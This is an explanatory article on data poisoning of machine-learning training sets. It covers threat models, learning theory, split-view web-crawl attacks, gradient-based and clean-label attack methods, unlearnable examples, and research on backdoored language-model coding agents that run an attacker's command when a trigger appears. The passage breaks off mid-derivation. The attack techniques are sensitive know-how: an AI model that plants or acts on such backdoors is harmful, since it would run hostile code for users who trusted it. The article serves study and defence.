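# Data poisoning of training sets: attacks, defences and preference-based fine-tuning

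## What data poisoning is and how bad data gets in

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training examples to make the trained model fail or misbehave. The attacker does not need access to the model. A spammer can poison a mail filter by sending messages that the filter will later learn from, and a stranger can poison an image model by buying a lapsed web domain that hosts images in a public dataset. Early research focused on spam filters and image classifiers, but the field now also covers large language models, including the stage at which developers tune them to human preferences.

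### Where the attack enters

A supervised learner starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ paired with the output $y_i$ that the model ought to give. The model $f_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ (billions of numbers in a large neural network), and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far its output on one example falls from the desired one. Training means choosing the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

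$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text, $y_i$ is the token (a word or word fragment) that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

Every example enters this average with the same weight, $1/n$, wherever it came from. Suppose some of the examples are poisoned. If the loss is smooth and training reaches a minimum, the gradients, which give the direction and strength of each example's pull on the parameters, sum to zero there. Writing $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$:

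$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\hat\theta) \;=\; -\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \nabla_\theta \ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

The model settles where the pull of the clean data balances the pull of the poisoned data. A handful of poisoned examples can shift that point a long way if each has a very large gradient, or if they all pull in a direction where the clean data exert little pull. Backdoors work in the second way. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract what the model learns about it. Finding the most damaging poison is hard because the attacker has to predict how the whole training run will respond, which is a bilevel problem (one optimisation nested inside another).

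Other attacks leave $\hat\theta$ unchanged and manipulate the inputs to the trained model. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these evasion attacks in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. For example, an attacker slightly perturbs a picture at test time so that an unpoisoned classifier mislabels it. A prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules also works through the input. Evasion takes new effort for each input, whereas poisoning puts the fault into the parameters, where it stays for every user until someone retrains or repairs the model. Backdoors combine elements of both, since the attacker first corrupts the training data and later has to get the trigger into an input.

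### Goal, powers, knowledge and budget

A claim that a model is "vulnerable to poisoning", or that a defence "works", means little without a description of the attacker. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), which covers more than 100 papers, describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. Capability can usefully be split into what the attacker can do to an example and how many examples the attacker can reach.

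Poisoning attacks commonly have one of three goals. An availability attack, also called "indiscriminate" or "untargeted", lowers the model's overall accuracy on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack changes the output on inputs chosen in advance, such as one person's photograph. The third goal is to plant a backdoor. A developer who measures accuracy on clean test data will notice a successful availability attack but may miss the other two. For those, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

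An attacker may be able to add examples, alter existing ones, or relabel them, but few real attackers can do all three. Someone who buys a domain that hosts images from a public dataset can replace the images but not their captions, which are stored in an index that the buyer cannot edit. A hired labeller can change only the labels. An attack that only changes labels is a label-flip attack. If a human will check the labels, the attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example still has a label that the checker would accept. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also describes a much stronger attacker, to whom the victim has outsourced training. This attacker controls the whole process and only has to return a model that passes the victim's accuracy tests.

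A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training algorithm. A black-box attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model and designs the poison against that. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that such poison often transfers to the target model. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they are the right ones for judging a defence, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the training details leak.

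The poisoning budget is expressed either as a share of the data (the poisoning rate) or as a number of examples, $k$. An attack can seem negligible as a rate but substantial as a count. A thousand images are only 0.00025% of a dataset of 400 million, but placing them by hand takes a lot of work, and they are enough to do harm. For language models, the evidence suggests that the count predicts an attack's success better than the rate in at least some settings.

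### Two models of corruption, and why chosen errors are worse

Theorists usually reduce all this to one of two models. The older comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 supposed that the data come from a mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q,$$

where $P$ is the distribution one wants to learn about, $Q$ is any distribution whatever, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of contamination. Each example is good with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and bad with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker picks $Q$ but does not see the particular good examples that turn up, and cannot remove any of them.

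The stronger model starts with $n$ good examples drawn from $P$. The adversary then inspects the entire sample and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ examples with anything. This adversary can delete as well as insert. If 1% of the patients in a medical dataset have a rare disease, an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can remove all of them, which no choice of $Q$ can do in Huber's model. A guarantee against the stronger adversary also covers Huber's model, apart from chance variation in how many bad examples the mixture produces.

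Under either model, corrupted data can do far more harm than random errors at the same rate. One reason is that random errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of size one with random signs leave a sum of about ten, while a hundred with the same sign add up to a hundred. The other reason is that an attacker can put all the errors where the honest data are sparse.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li made this second point exact in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988). Take two candidate rules that agree on a common input $u$ and disagree on a rare input $v$, which occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. Let an adversary control a fraction $\beta$ of the examples and spend all of it on copies of $v$ with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies of $v$ arrive at rate $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and wrong ones at rate $\beta$. The two rates are equal when

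$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess about $v$, and if it guesses wrongly its error is $\varepsilon$. No algorithm, however much computing power or data it has, can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ against such an adversary.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the adversary needs to control just under 1% of the examples. If 1% of all labels were instead flipped at random, about 99% of the labels on $v$ would still be right, and a simple majority would give the correct label. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in the same year that a learner can overcome random label flips at any rate below one half, given enough examples. More data does not help in the malicious case if the adversary's share stays fixed, because the mislabelled copies of $v$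 increase in proportion to the correct ones.

Large neural networks also tolerate a great deal of random label noise, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. This tolerance was one reason developers felt safe training on unchecked data. But in earlier experiments on uncurated data, targeted attacks and backdoors had succeeded at poisoning rates as low as 0.001%.

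### From spam filters to a large field

Kearns and Li's work was learning theory and involved no actual attacks. The practical study of attacks on learning systems came out of computer security. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to work on spam in the 2000s, when researchers found that small changes to a message could get it past a filter, which is a form of evasion. Marco Barreno and colleagues then developed a framework that distinguished evasion from poisoning, and Zhao and colleagues credit them with introducing poisoning attacks.

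In 2006 Roberto Perdisci and colleagues demonstrated an attack that used fake network traffic to mislead a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, by sending it mail full of ordinary words. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to discard legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make it useless. This was an availability attack, and the same paper also described a targeted attack that blocked particular messages the victim was expecting.

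Adversarial machine learning grew greatly after 2014, when researchers found that tiny perturbations could fool deep neural networks. Many people now think the field began then, a belief that Tekeste and colleagues try to correct. By 2023 there were about 6,000 papers on the subject and "almost no 'real' attacks", according to Carlini (2023) in the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*. His explanation for poisoning was that hundreds of papers assumed the attacker could already modify the training set and then studied the damage, while very few examined how the attacker would get the bad data in.

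### Web crawls

The datasets behind large models are too big for anyone to read, and often too big to distribute. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions for some 400 million images, which users must download themselves. Carlini and colleagues noticed that users may therefore receive something different from what the curators saw, because domain registrations lapse and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides what its addresses return. They named attacks that exploit this difference split-view poisoning. At mid-2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 images, for no more than \$60 a year, and the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset, for the same sum. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under \$1,000.

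To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served nothing from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their place could have poisoned. They then simulated attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 images but kept the captions, a newly trained image model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Another attack, which also replaced 1,000 images, got a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work in more than 90% of attempts.

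This attacker resembles the stronger of the two theoretical adversaries because they can use the published list to choose which examples to replace, though only among those whose domains are for sale.

A second way to insert bad data is to edit Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore time an edit to land just before the visit, and it stays in the snapshot permanently even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. The paper's name for this is frontrunning.

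This work showed that poisoning was feasible, but it did not affect a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed too. They found one in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, but it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The search was coarse and might have missed a careful attacker. About 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed measurably by August 2022, apparently mostly for ordinary reasons such as resizing or removal, and the researchers could inspect only a sample of the domains by hand.

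Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each image, so that a downloader can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check after the researchers warned their maintainers. However, the check also rejects every harmlessly resized image. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version did not include hashes.

More recent work extends the web route to software that acts on a user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained language models from scratch on a corpus with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. These were experimental models, small by current standards, so this too is a demonstration of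 feasibility, but it shows that a backdoor can survive later clean training.

### Shared datasets and checkpoints

Developers who cannot afford to train a model from scratch download one and fine-tune it, often on data uploaded by strangers, or download a checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) that a stranger has already fine-tuned. In *Trained to betray*, a report published on Microsoft's security blog on 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

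*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the report, fine-tuned two open models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recorded coding sessions. Some of these sessions taught the model to issue a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared in the material it was working on. The study then tested the models on five public code repositories that were not used in training. At poisoning rates of 10% or less, tested with only one of the three harmful commands, the attack never succeeded on these repositories, although it sometimes did on tasks like those in the training data. At 25% the average success rate was between 33% and 63%, depending on the model and the command, and at 50% it was between 84% and 95%. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks restored some or all of the coding ability lost to the poisoning but did not remove the backdoor. The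 attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% on the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% on the larger one.

Syros and colleagues measure the poisoning rate against the clean data alone, and they paired each poisoned session with an extra clean one, so their "50%" is a quarter of what the model trained on. Someone who slips a few bad files into a popular dataset will rarely supply that much of a victim's training mix, but someone who publishes a finished checkpoint can use any rate. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger of untrusted checkpoints than of the danger of shared datasets. Comparing the 10% here with Zhang's 0.1% does not show that fine-tuning is the safer stage, because the two attacks differ in design and 10% of this fine-tuning set is only about 240 sessions, while 0.1% of a pretraining corpus can be a vast number of documents. The experiments used the researchers'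 own copies of the models, so they again show only that the attack is feasible.

### Annotators and users

Paid annotators label many datasets, and for preference-based fine-tuning they decide which of two responses is better. They can poison data without any technical skill. Dataset builders usually check quality by giving the same item to several annotators and comparing their answers. This catches a careless worker, and probably a lone malicious one, but it is much less effective against a group that has agreed on the same wrong answer. Researchers study this kind of poisoning by flipping labels in their own copies of a dataset. Their experiments show what a dishonest annotator could achieve, but not whether one has ever damaged a deployed model.

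Users are a documented source of harmful data. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations, and users soon had it producing offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites Tay, along with Chinese and Korean chatbots that failed in the same way, as evidence that poisoning already happens in practice. The survey also describes how extremists corrupted Google's image search by uploading pictures of portable ovens labelled as Jewish baby strollers.

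These incidents do not really contradict Carlini's remark about the scarcity of real attacks, since he and his colleagues were looking for tampering with web-scale training sets. They are also weak evidence of poisoning, because nobody knows what share of Tay's input was hostile, and press accounts at the time attributed some of its worst output to a feature that repeated what users typed. Still, attackers could poison a model this way wherever a developer trains on what users submit, and researchers have since altered language models in experiments using only users' votes on answers.

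### Public campaigns

Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, recruits openly, though most attackers would rather go unnoticed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project supplies links to corrupted data, and website owners hide the links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. The data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. According to an anonymous participant, the people behind the project work at major American AI companies. On their website, they call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

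That makes it an availability attack, and nobody has shown that it has affected a model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and how easily the companies can filter the material out. The campaign may also have little effect because ordinary bugs, which aren't tailored to a particular model or training set, are closer to random noise than to chosen errors, and the web is already full of buggy code. It would probably need a far larger share of the data to lower a large model's general ability than the thousand images that were enough against a single picture.

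## Attacks that damage the whole model

The damage an availability attack does depends heavily on the model. One well-placed example can badly damage a small linear classifier, while a thousand mislabelled images may have almost no effect on a deep network.

### Flipping labels

The simplest availability attack is to flip labels. Take a linear classifier that sorts an input $x$ into one of two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of $w^\top x$. With plenty of data, fitting the weights $w$ by least squares gives

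$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

Suppose the attacker flips a random share $\rho$ of the labels. Each flip turns $yx$ into $-yx$, so the average $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is multiplied by $1-2\rho$, and $w$ shrinks with it. As long as $\rho$ is below one half, $w$ keeps its direction, so the sign of $w^\top x$ doesn't change and the classifier makes the same decisions it would have made on clean data. In a finite dataset, the flips add noise, which lowers accuracy slightly.

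In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added 3% more images to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They had changed the labels of the added images by a fixed rule that ignored the picture. This lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, from 92.35% to 90.83%.

An attacker who picks the set $S$ of examples to flip changes the sum of the $y_i x_i$ by $-2\sum_{i\in S} y_i x_i$. If those vectors all point roughly the same way, the changes add up, and $w$ changes direction as well as shrinking. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2012 that random flips can do far less damage than the best ones. Finding the best ones is hard, because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and the attacker would have to retrain the model to test each.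 The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general, so attackers use heuristics.

### One bad point against eleven good ones

A flipped example keeps its original input. An attacker who can also choose the input can do much more damage, as a very small regression shows. Put eleven points at $(1, 1)$ and one poisoned point at $(10, -10)$, and fit a line through the origin by least squares. The slope is

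$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{11 - 100}{11 + 100} = -\frac{89}{111} \approx -0.80.$$

Without the poisoned point it would be 1. One example in twelve has reversed the relationship between input and output.

To see why, rewrite the slope as a weighted average of the slopes $y_i/x_i$ that the points would give on their own:

$$\hat w = \sum_i h_i\,\frac{y_i}{x_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

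The weight $h_i$ is the point's leverage, which depends only on the inputs. Each good point has leverage $1/111$, and the poisoned point has $100/111$, or 90% of the total. If the attacker had put the poisoned point at $(1, -1)$, where it would give the same slope of $-1$ on its own, its leverage would have been only $1/12$ and the fitted slope would have been 0.83.

Leverage also helps to hide the poison. At $x = 10$ the fitted line is at $-8.02$, so it misses the poisoned point by 1.98. It misses each good point by 1.80. Someone who looked for the example with the largest error would find one that is barely worse than the rest, because the line has already moved towards it. (Robust losses and trimming, the subject of a later section, have to cope with the same twelve points.)

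### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

For a larger model, the attacker has to search for good positions. Let $V(\theta)$ be the loss on clean validation data, which serves as a measure of the damage, and let $J(\theta, D_p)$ be the total training loss on the clean data together with the poisoned examples $D_p$. The attack is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; V\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(D_p) = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta, D_p).$$

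The attacker chooses the poison at the outer level, and the victim trains the model at the inner level. Trial and error would need a training run for every candidate, so attackers compute how $V$ changes as a poisoned example moves and shift the example in the direction that raises $V$.

Consider a single poisoned input $x_p$ whose label stays fixed. When training ends at a minimum, the gradient of $J$ is zero:

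$$\nabla_\theta J\big(\hat\theta(x_p),\, x_p\big) = 0.$$

This must stay true as $x_p$ moves, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $x_p$ is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p} + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta J.$$

By the implicit function theorem, $\hat\theta$ varies smoothly with $x_p$ near such a point if $H$ is invertible. Solving for $d\hat\theta/dx_p$ and applying the chain rule gives

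$$\frac{dV}{dx_p} = -\,\nabla_\theta V^\top\; H^{-1}\; \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}.$$

The first term, $\nabla_\theta V$, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the validation loss fastest. The last term is the rate at which the poisoned example's pull on the parameters changes as the attacker alters the example. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse converts a change in pull into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves only slightly, $H^{-1}$ is large and a weak pull changes the parameters a lot.

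In the twelve-point example, with a loss of half the squared error, $H$ is $\sum_i x_i^2 = 111$. The formula gives $d\hat w/dx_p \approx +0.054$ at $(10, -10)$, so moving the poisoned point further out would bring the slope back up, and the attacker should move it inwards instead. If its output stays at $-10$, the best position is near $x = 4.6$, where the slope reaches $-1.09$. The point has less leverage there (66%), but a line fitted to it alone would be steeper.

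### The cost of the inverse Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) attacked a small image network with about 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have some 200 billion entries, and the attacker would have to recompute it every time a poisoned point changed.

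Attackers can avoid the inversion by solving the linear system $Hv = \nabla_\theta V$ for the one vector $v$ they need. The conjugate gradient method does this using only products of $H$ with a vector, and the difference between two gradients taken at nearby parameters approximates such a product. The formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a deep network well before that.

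Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, save on retraining. They estimate what happens to the parameters when an example $z$ enters the training loss with a small weight $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; z).$$

An attacker can train the model once and then estimate the effect of adding any candidate example. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* credits Koh and Liang with showing in 2017 that this is equivalent to the gradient-based attack. But the estimate is linear and can be badly wrong for the points that do the most harm. With the eleven good points, the Hessian $H$ is 11, so the estimated effect of adding $(10, -10)$ is to change the slope by $-200/11$, to about $-17$. The true change is $-200/111$, because the new point also raises the Hessian to 111.

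Muñoz-González and colleagues' back-gradient method does not need a minimum at all. It replaces the inner problem with a fixed number $T$ of gradient descent steps and differentiates through them from last to first. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running the updates backwards. Near a minimum, with step size $\eta$, this amounts to approximating the inverse Hessian by a truncated sum:

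$$H^{-1} \approx \eta \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H)^k.$$

The cost grows in proportion to $T$, and between 60 and 200 steps were enough in their main experiments.

### Results on simple models

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, were the first to use this kind of gradient against a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained linear support vector machines to tell apart two handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0) on 100 images. Then they copied an image, flipped its label and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the error on 500 validation images. In the runs they illustrate, this one image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping the label alone did. The adjustments were visible, and a 7 labelled "1" gradually came to look more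 like a 1.

Those numbers are striking for an attack that poisoned only about 1% of the data, but Biggio and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knew the whole training set and could choose the poisoned data's label. Results also varied widely between runs because the datasets were so small.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also used small training sets. On a spam dataset, they trained three models on 100 emails each and added up to 20 poisoned ones. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images of all ten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of logistic regression and did much more harm than random label flips.

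They then attacked the 450,000-parameter network, which was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish three digits. Ten optimised images made no significant difference to its error. Ten images optimised against logistic regression on the same task raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random flips. The same images had no effect on the network.

An attacker has more freedom in regression than in classification, because the output can be any number in a range. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues optimised the input and output of each poisoned point together. They tested the attack on data about house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times the clean model's.

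For warfarin, at the 20% poisoning rate and with LASSO, a common form of linear regression, the predicted dose changed by more than 139% for half the patients and by more than 358% for a tenth. At the 8% rate, it still changed by about 75% or more for half the patients. Every poisoned value stayed within the range of the real data, unlike the absurd values in the twelve-point example.

The best poisoned points tended to lie at the corners of that range, where leverage is high. Jagielski and colleagues used this to build a faster attack. It draws points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds the inputs to the corners and sets each output to whichever extreme does more harm. It took a fraction of a second, compared with several minutes for the optimised attack, and was usually only somewhat weaker. The optimised attack did less damage on the loan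 data, which a straight line already fitted poorly.

### Why deep networks are harder to damage

Most of these experiments used about a thousand training examples or fewer. Lu and colleagues (2022) repeated older attacks on subsets of MNIST of different sizes, always with 3% poison, and found that the attacks grew weaker as the training set grew. On the full dataset, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours of computation and lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (the standard design for images) by 0.09 percentage points.

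Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), trains a second neural network to produce all the poisoned images at once. It uses the conjugate gradient shortcut and doesn't change the labels. It did better, but lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, by only 5.54 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs.

That could mean that deep networks resist this kind of poisoning or that the attacks were poor. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first damaged a trained model directly, by editing its parameters, and then looked for poisoned data that would make training arrive at those parameters. The condition is the balance of pulls that holds at any minimum. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients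 at the target parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the attacker needs

$$g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0.$$

Their attack, gradient cancelling, adjusts the poisoned inputs until this sum is as close to zero as possible. It avoids the bilevel problem because the target parameters stay fixed.

For least squares, the attacker can satisfy the equation at any $\varepsilon$ above zero, since a single point can have an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction. Logistic regression is different. To hold the model at bad weights $w$, the poison has to counteract the clean data's pull away from $w$. Only examples that $w$ classifies correctly pull that way, and their pull fades as the model becomes more confident about them. Measured by its inner product with $w$, the pull of one example can never exceed about 0.28. This gives a minimum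 budget:

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{w^\top g_{\text{clean}}}{0.28},\; 0\right\}.$$

Below $\tau$, no poisoned dataset can produce those weights. Similar limits apply to the last layer of a neural network, but there they are only necessary conditions.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data. The figures for gradient cancelling come from the 2023 paper, and the others come from the 2022 paper.

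| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | TGDA | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

So part of the earlier robustness was due to weak attacks. The threshold is also a weaker guide to practical damage than it seems. By the paper's estimate, reproducing the damaged ResNet-18 exactly would take more poisoned examples than clean ones. That target model had lost 21.69 points, but 3% poison was enough to cause well over half of that loss without reproducing the target exactly.

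Some of the attack's strength on MNIST came from pixel values that no real image contains. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss fell from 9.55 points to 5.87 for the convolutional network and roughly halved for logistic regression.

The networks in the table are also far less sensitive to label flips than logistic regression is, probably because they have more capacity. Moving a linear boundary to fit one bad example changes the model's decisions elsewhere, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a deep network can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse on clean ones. That protects overall accuracy, but it also allows the network to learn backdoors.

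*Wild Patterns Reloaded* left open whether availability attacks can seriously harm deep networks in practical settings. The 2023 results make such harm seem more plausible, but the amount of data an attacker must poison is still an obstacle. Three per cent of LAION-400M would be 12 million images, 300 times the number in the lapsed-domain example.

### Unlearnable examples

An attacker who can alter every training image can stop a deep network from learning much at all. People usually propose this as a form of protection, in which someone adds faint noise to photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a version called error-minimising noise and tried it in a case study on face recognition. Each image $x_i$ gets its own small perturbation $\delta_i$, chosen to solve

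$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $r$ keeps the noise too faint to see. It may seem odd that an attack should lower the training loss. The noise works by making the images too easy. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes the common explanation, which is that the noise acts as a shortcut: the network learns to predict the label from the noise, its loss drops, and little gradient remains to teach it what the pictures show. New photographs contain no such noise, so the network does badly on them.

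The protection is fragile. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training, in which the developer trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, can defeat error-minimising noise, and proposes a stronger kind of noise. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some schemes still held up poorly against advanced defences. Its own scheme did better than 12 others against seven defences. Even so, a photograph that is already public keeps its old noise, and developers can keep trying new ways to train on it.

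A more basic weakness of using the method to damage someone else's model is that the attacker must alter nearly the whole dataset. The shortcut does not help the network classify clean images, so their loss stays high and their gradients push the network to learn real features. The altered images contribute little to the gradients because the network already fits them, so they act much like missing data. If someone alters 10,000 of 50,000 images, the developer ends up with roughly the model that the other 40,000 would have produced.

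Experiments with partly altered datasets are consistent with this. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that adding altered images to a clean set raised accuracy slightly above the clean-only level. The noise proposed in that paper, however, lowered accuracy slightly below that level when it covered 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), the best result for a new method was accuracy close to the clean-only baseline at most of the proportions of altered data. That is a success for someone who wants to keep their photographs from improving a model, but the model is still about as accurate as if those photographs had never been in the dataset.

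## Attacks on chosen inputs and backdoors

If nobody checks the labels, an attacker can easily make a deep network misclassify a particular photograph by adding it to the training set with the wrong label, which the network will memorise. Researchers have looked for clean-label attacks with the same effect.

### Feature collision

Most of the layers in a deep image classifier turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, its features, and the last layer applies a linear rule to those numbers. Two images that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a network mistake a chosen fish for a dog. They started from an ordinary photograph of a dog, $b$, and altered it to solve

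$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the photograph of the fish. The first term moves the image towards the fish in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the dog, with $\beta$ setting the balance. A checker will label the result "dog". When the victim trains the last layer to agree with that label, the fish tends to come along, because for any weights $w$

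$$\big|w^\top\varphi(p) - w^\top\varphi(t)\big| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\varphi(p)-\varphi(t)\|.$$

The right side is small, so a rule that places $p$ well inside the dog class has to place $t$ there too.

Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, using 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the exact weights of the other layers. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

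The attack is much weaker when the victim retrains every layer. The network then adjusts its early layers until the poisoned image's features return to those of its own class, while the target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisoned images and blending a faint copy of the target into each, which makes the poisoned images and the target harder to separate. This worked up to 60% of the time on a small network.

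Feature collision also needs a good guess at $\varphi$. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, aimed at networks the attacker has never seen. Their poisoned images surround the target in feature space, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$\varphi(t) \approx \sum_j c_j\,\varphi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1.$$

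If a linear rule gives every $p_j$ a positive score, it also gives their weighted average a positive score. The attacker now has to enclose the target rather than hit a single point, which leaves more room for error when the victim's features differ from the attacker's. This is the convex polytope attack.

The idea has since spread to models that describe images. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 attack that aligns the features of one concept's images with those of another, so that the model describes the second concept when given an image of the first.

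### Gradient matching

Attacks on networks trained from scratch need a different approach, since there are no fixed features to collide with. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label attack that worked on such networks. It approximates the bilevel problem by differentiating through a few training steps, which takes a lot of compute. A few months later, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced a method that needs less compute in *Witches' Brew*.

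Let $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t), y_{\text{adv}}\big)$ be the loss on the target image $x_t$ with the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker cannot put that mislabelled image in the training set, but other images can produce a similar gradient. If training takes a step of size $\alpha$ along a gradient $g$, then to first order

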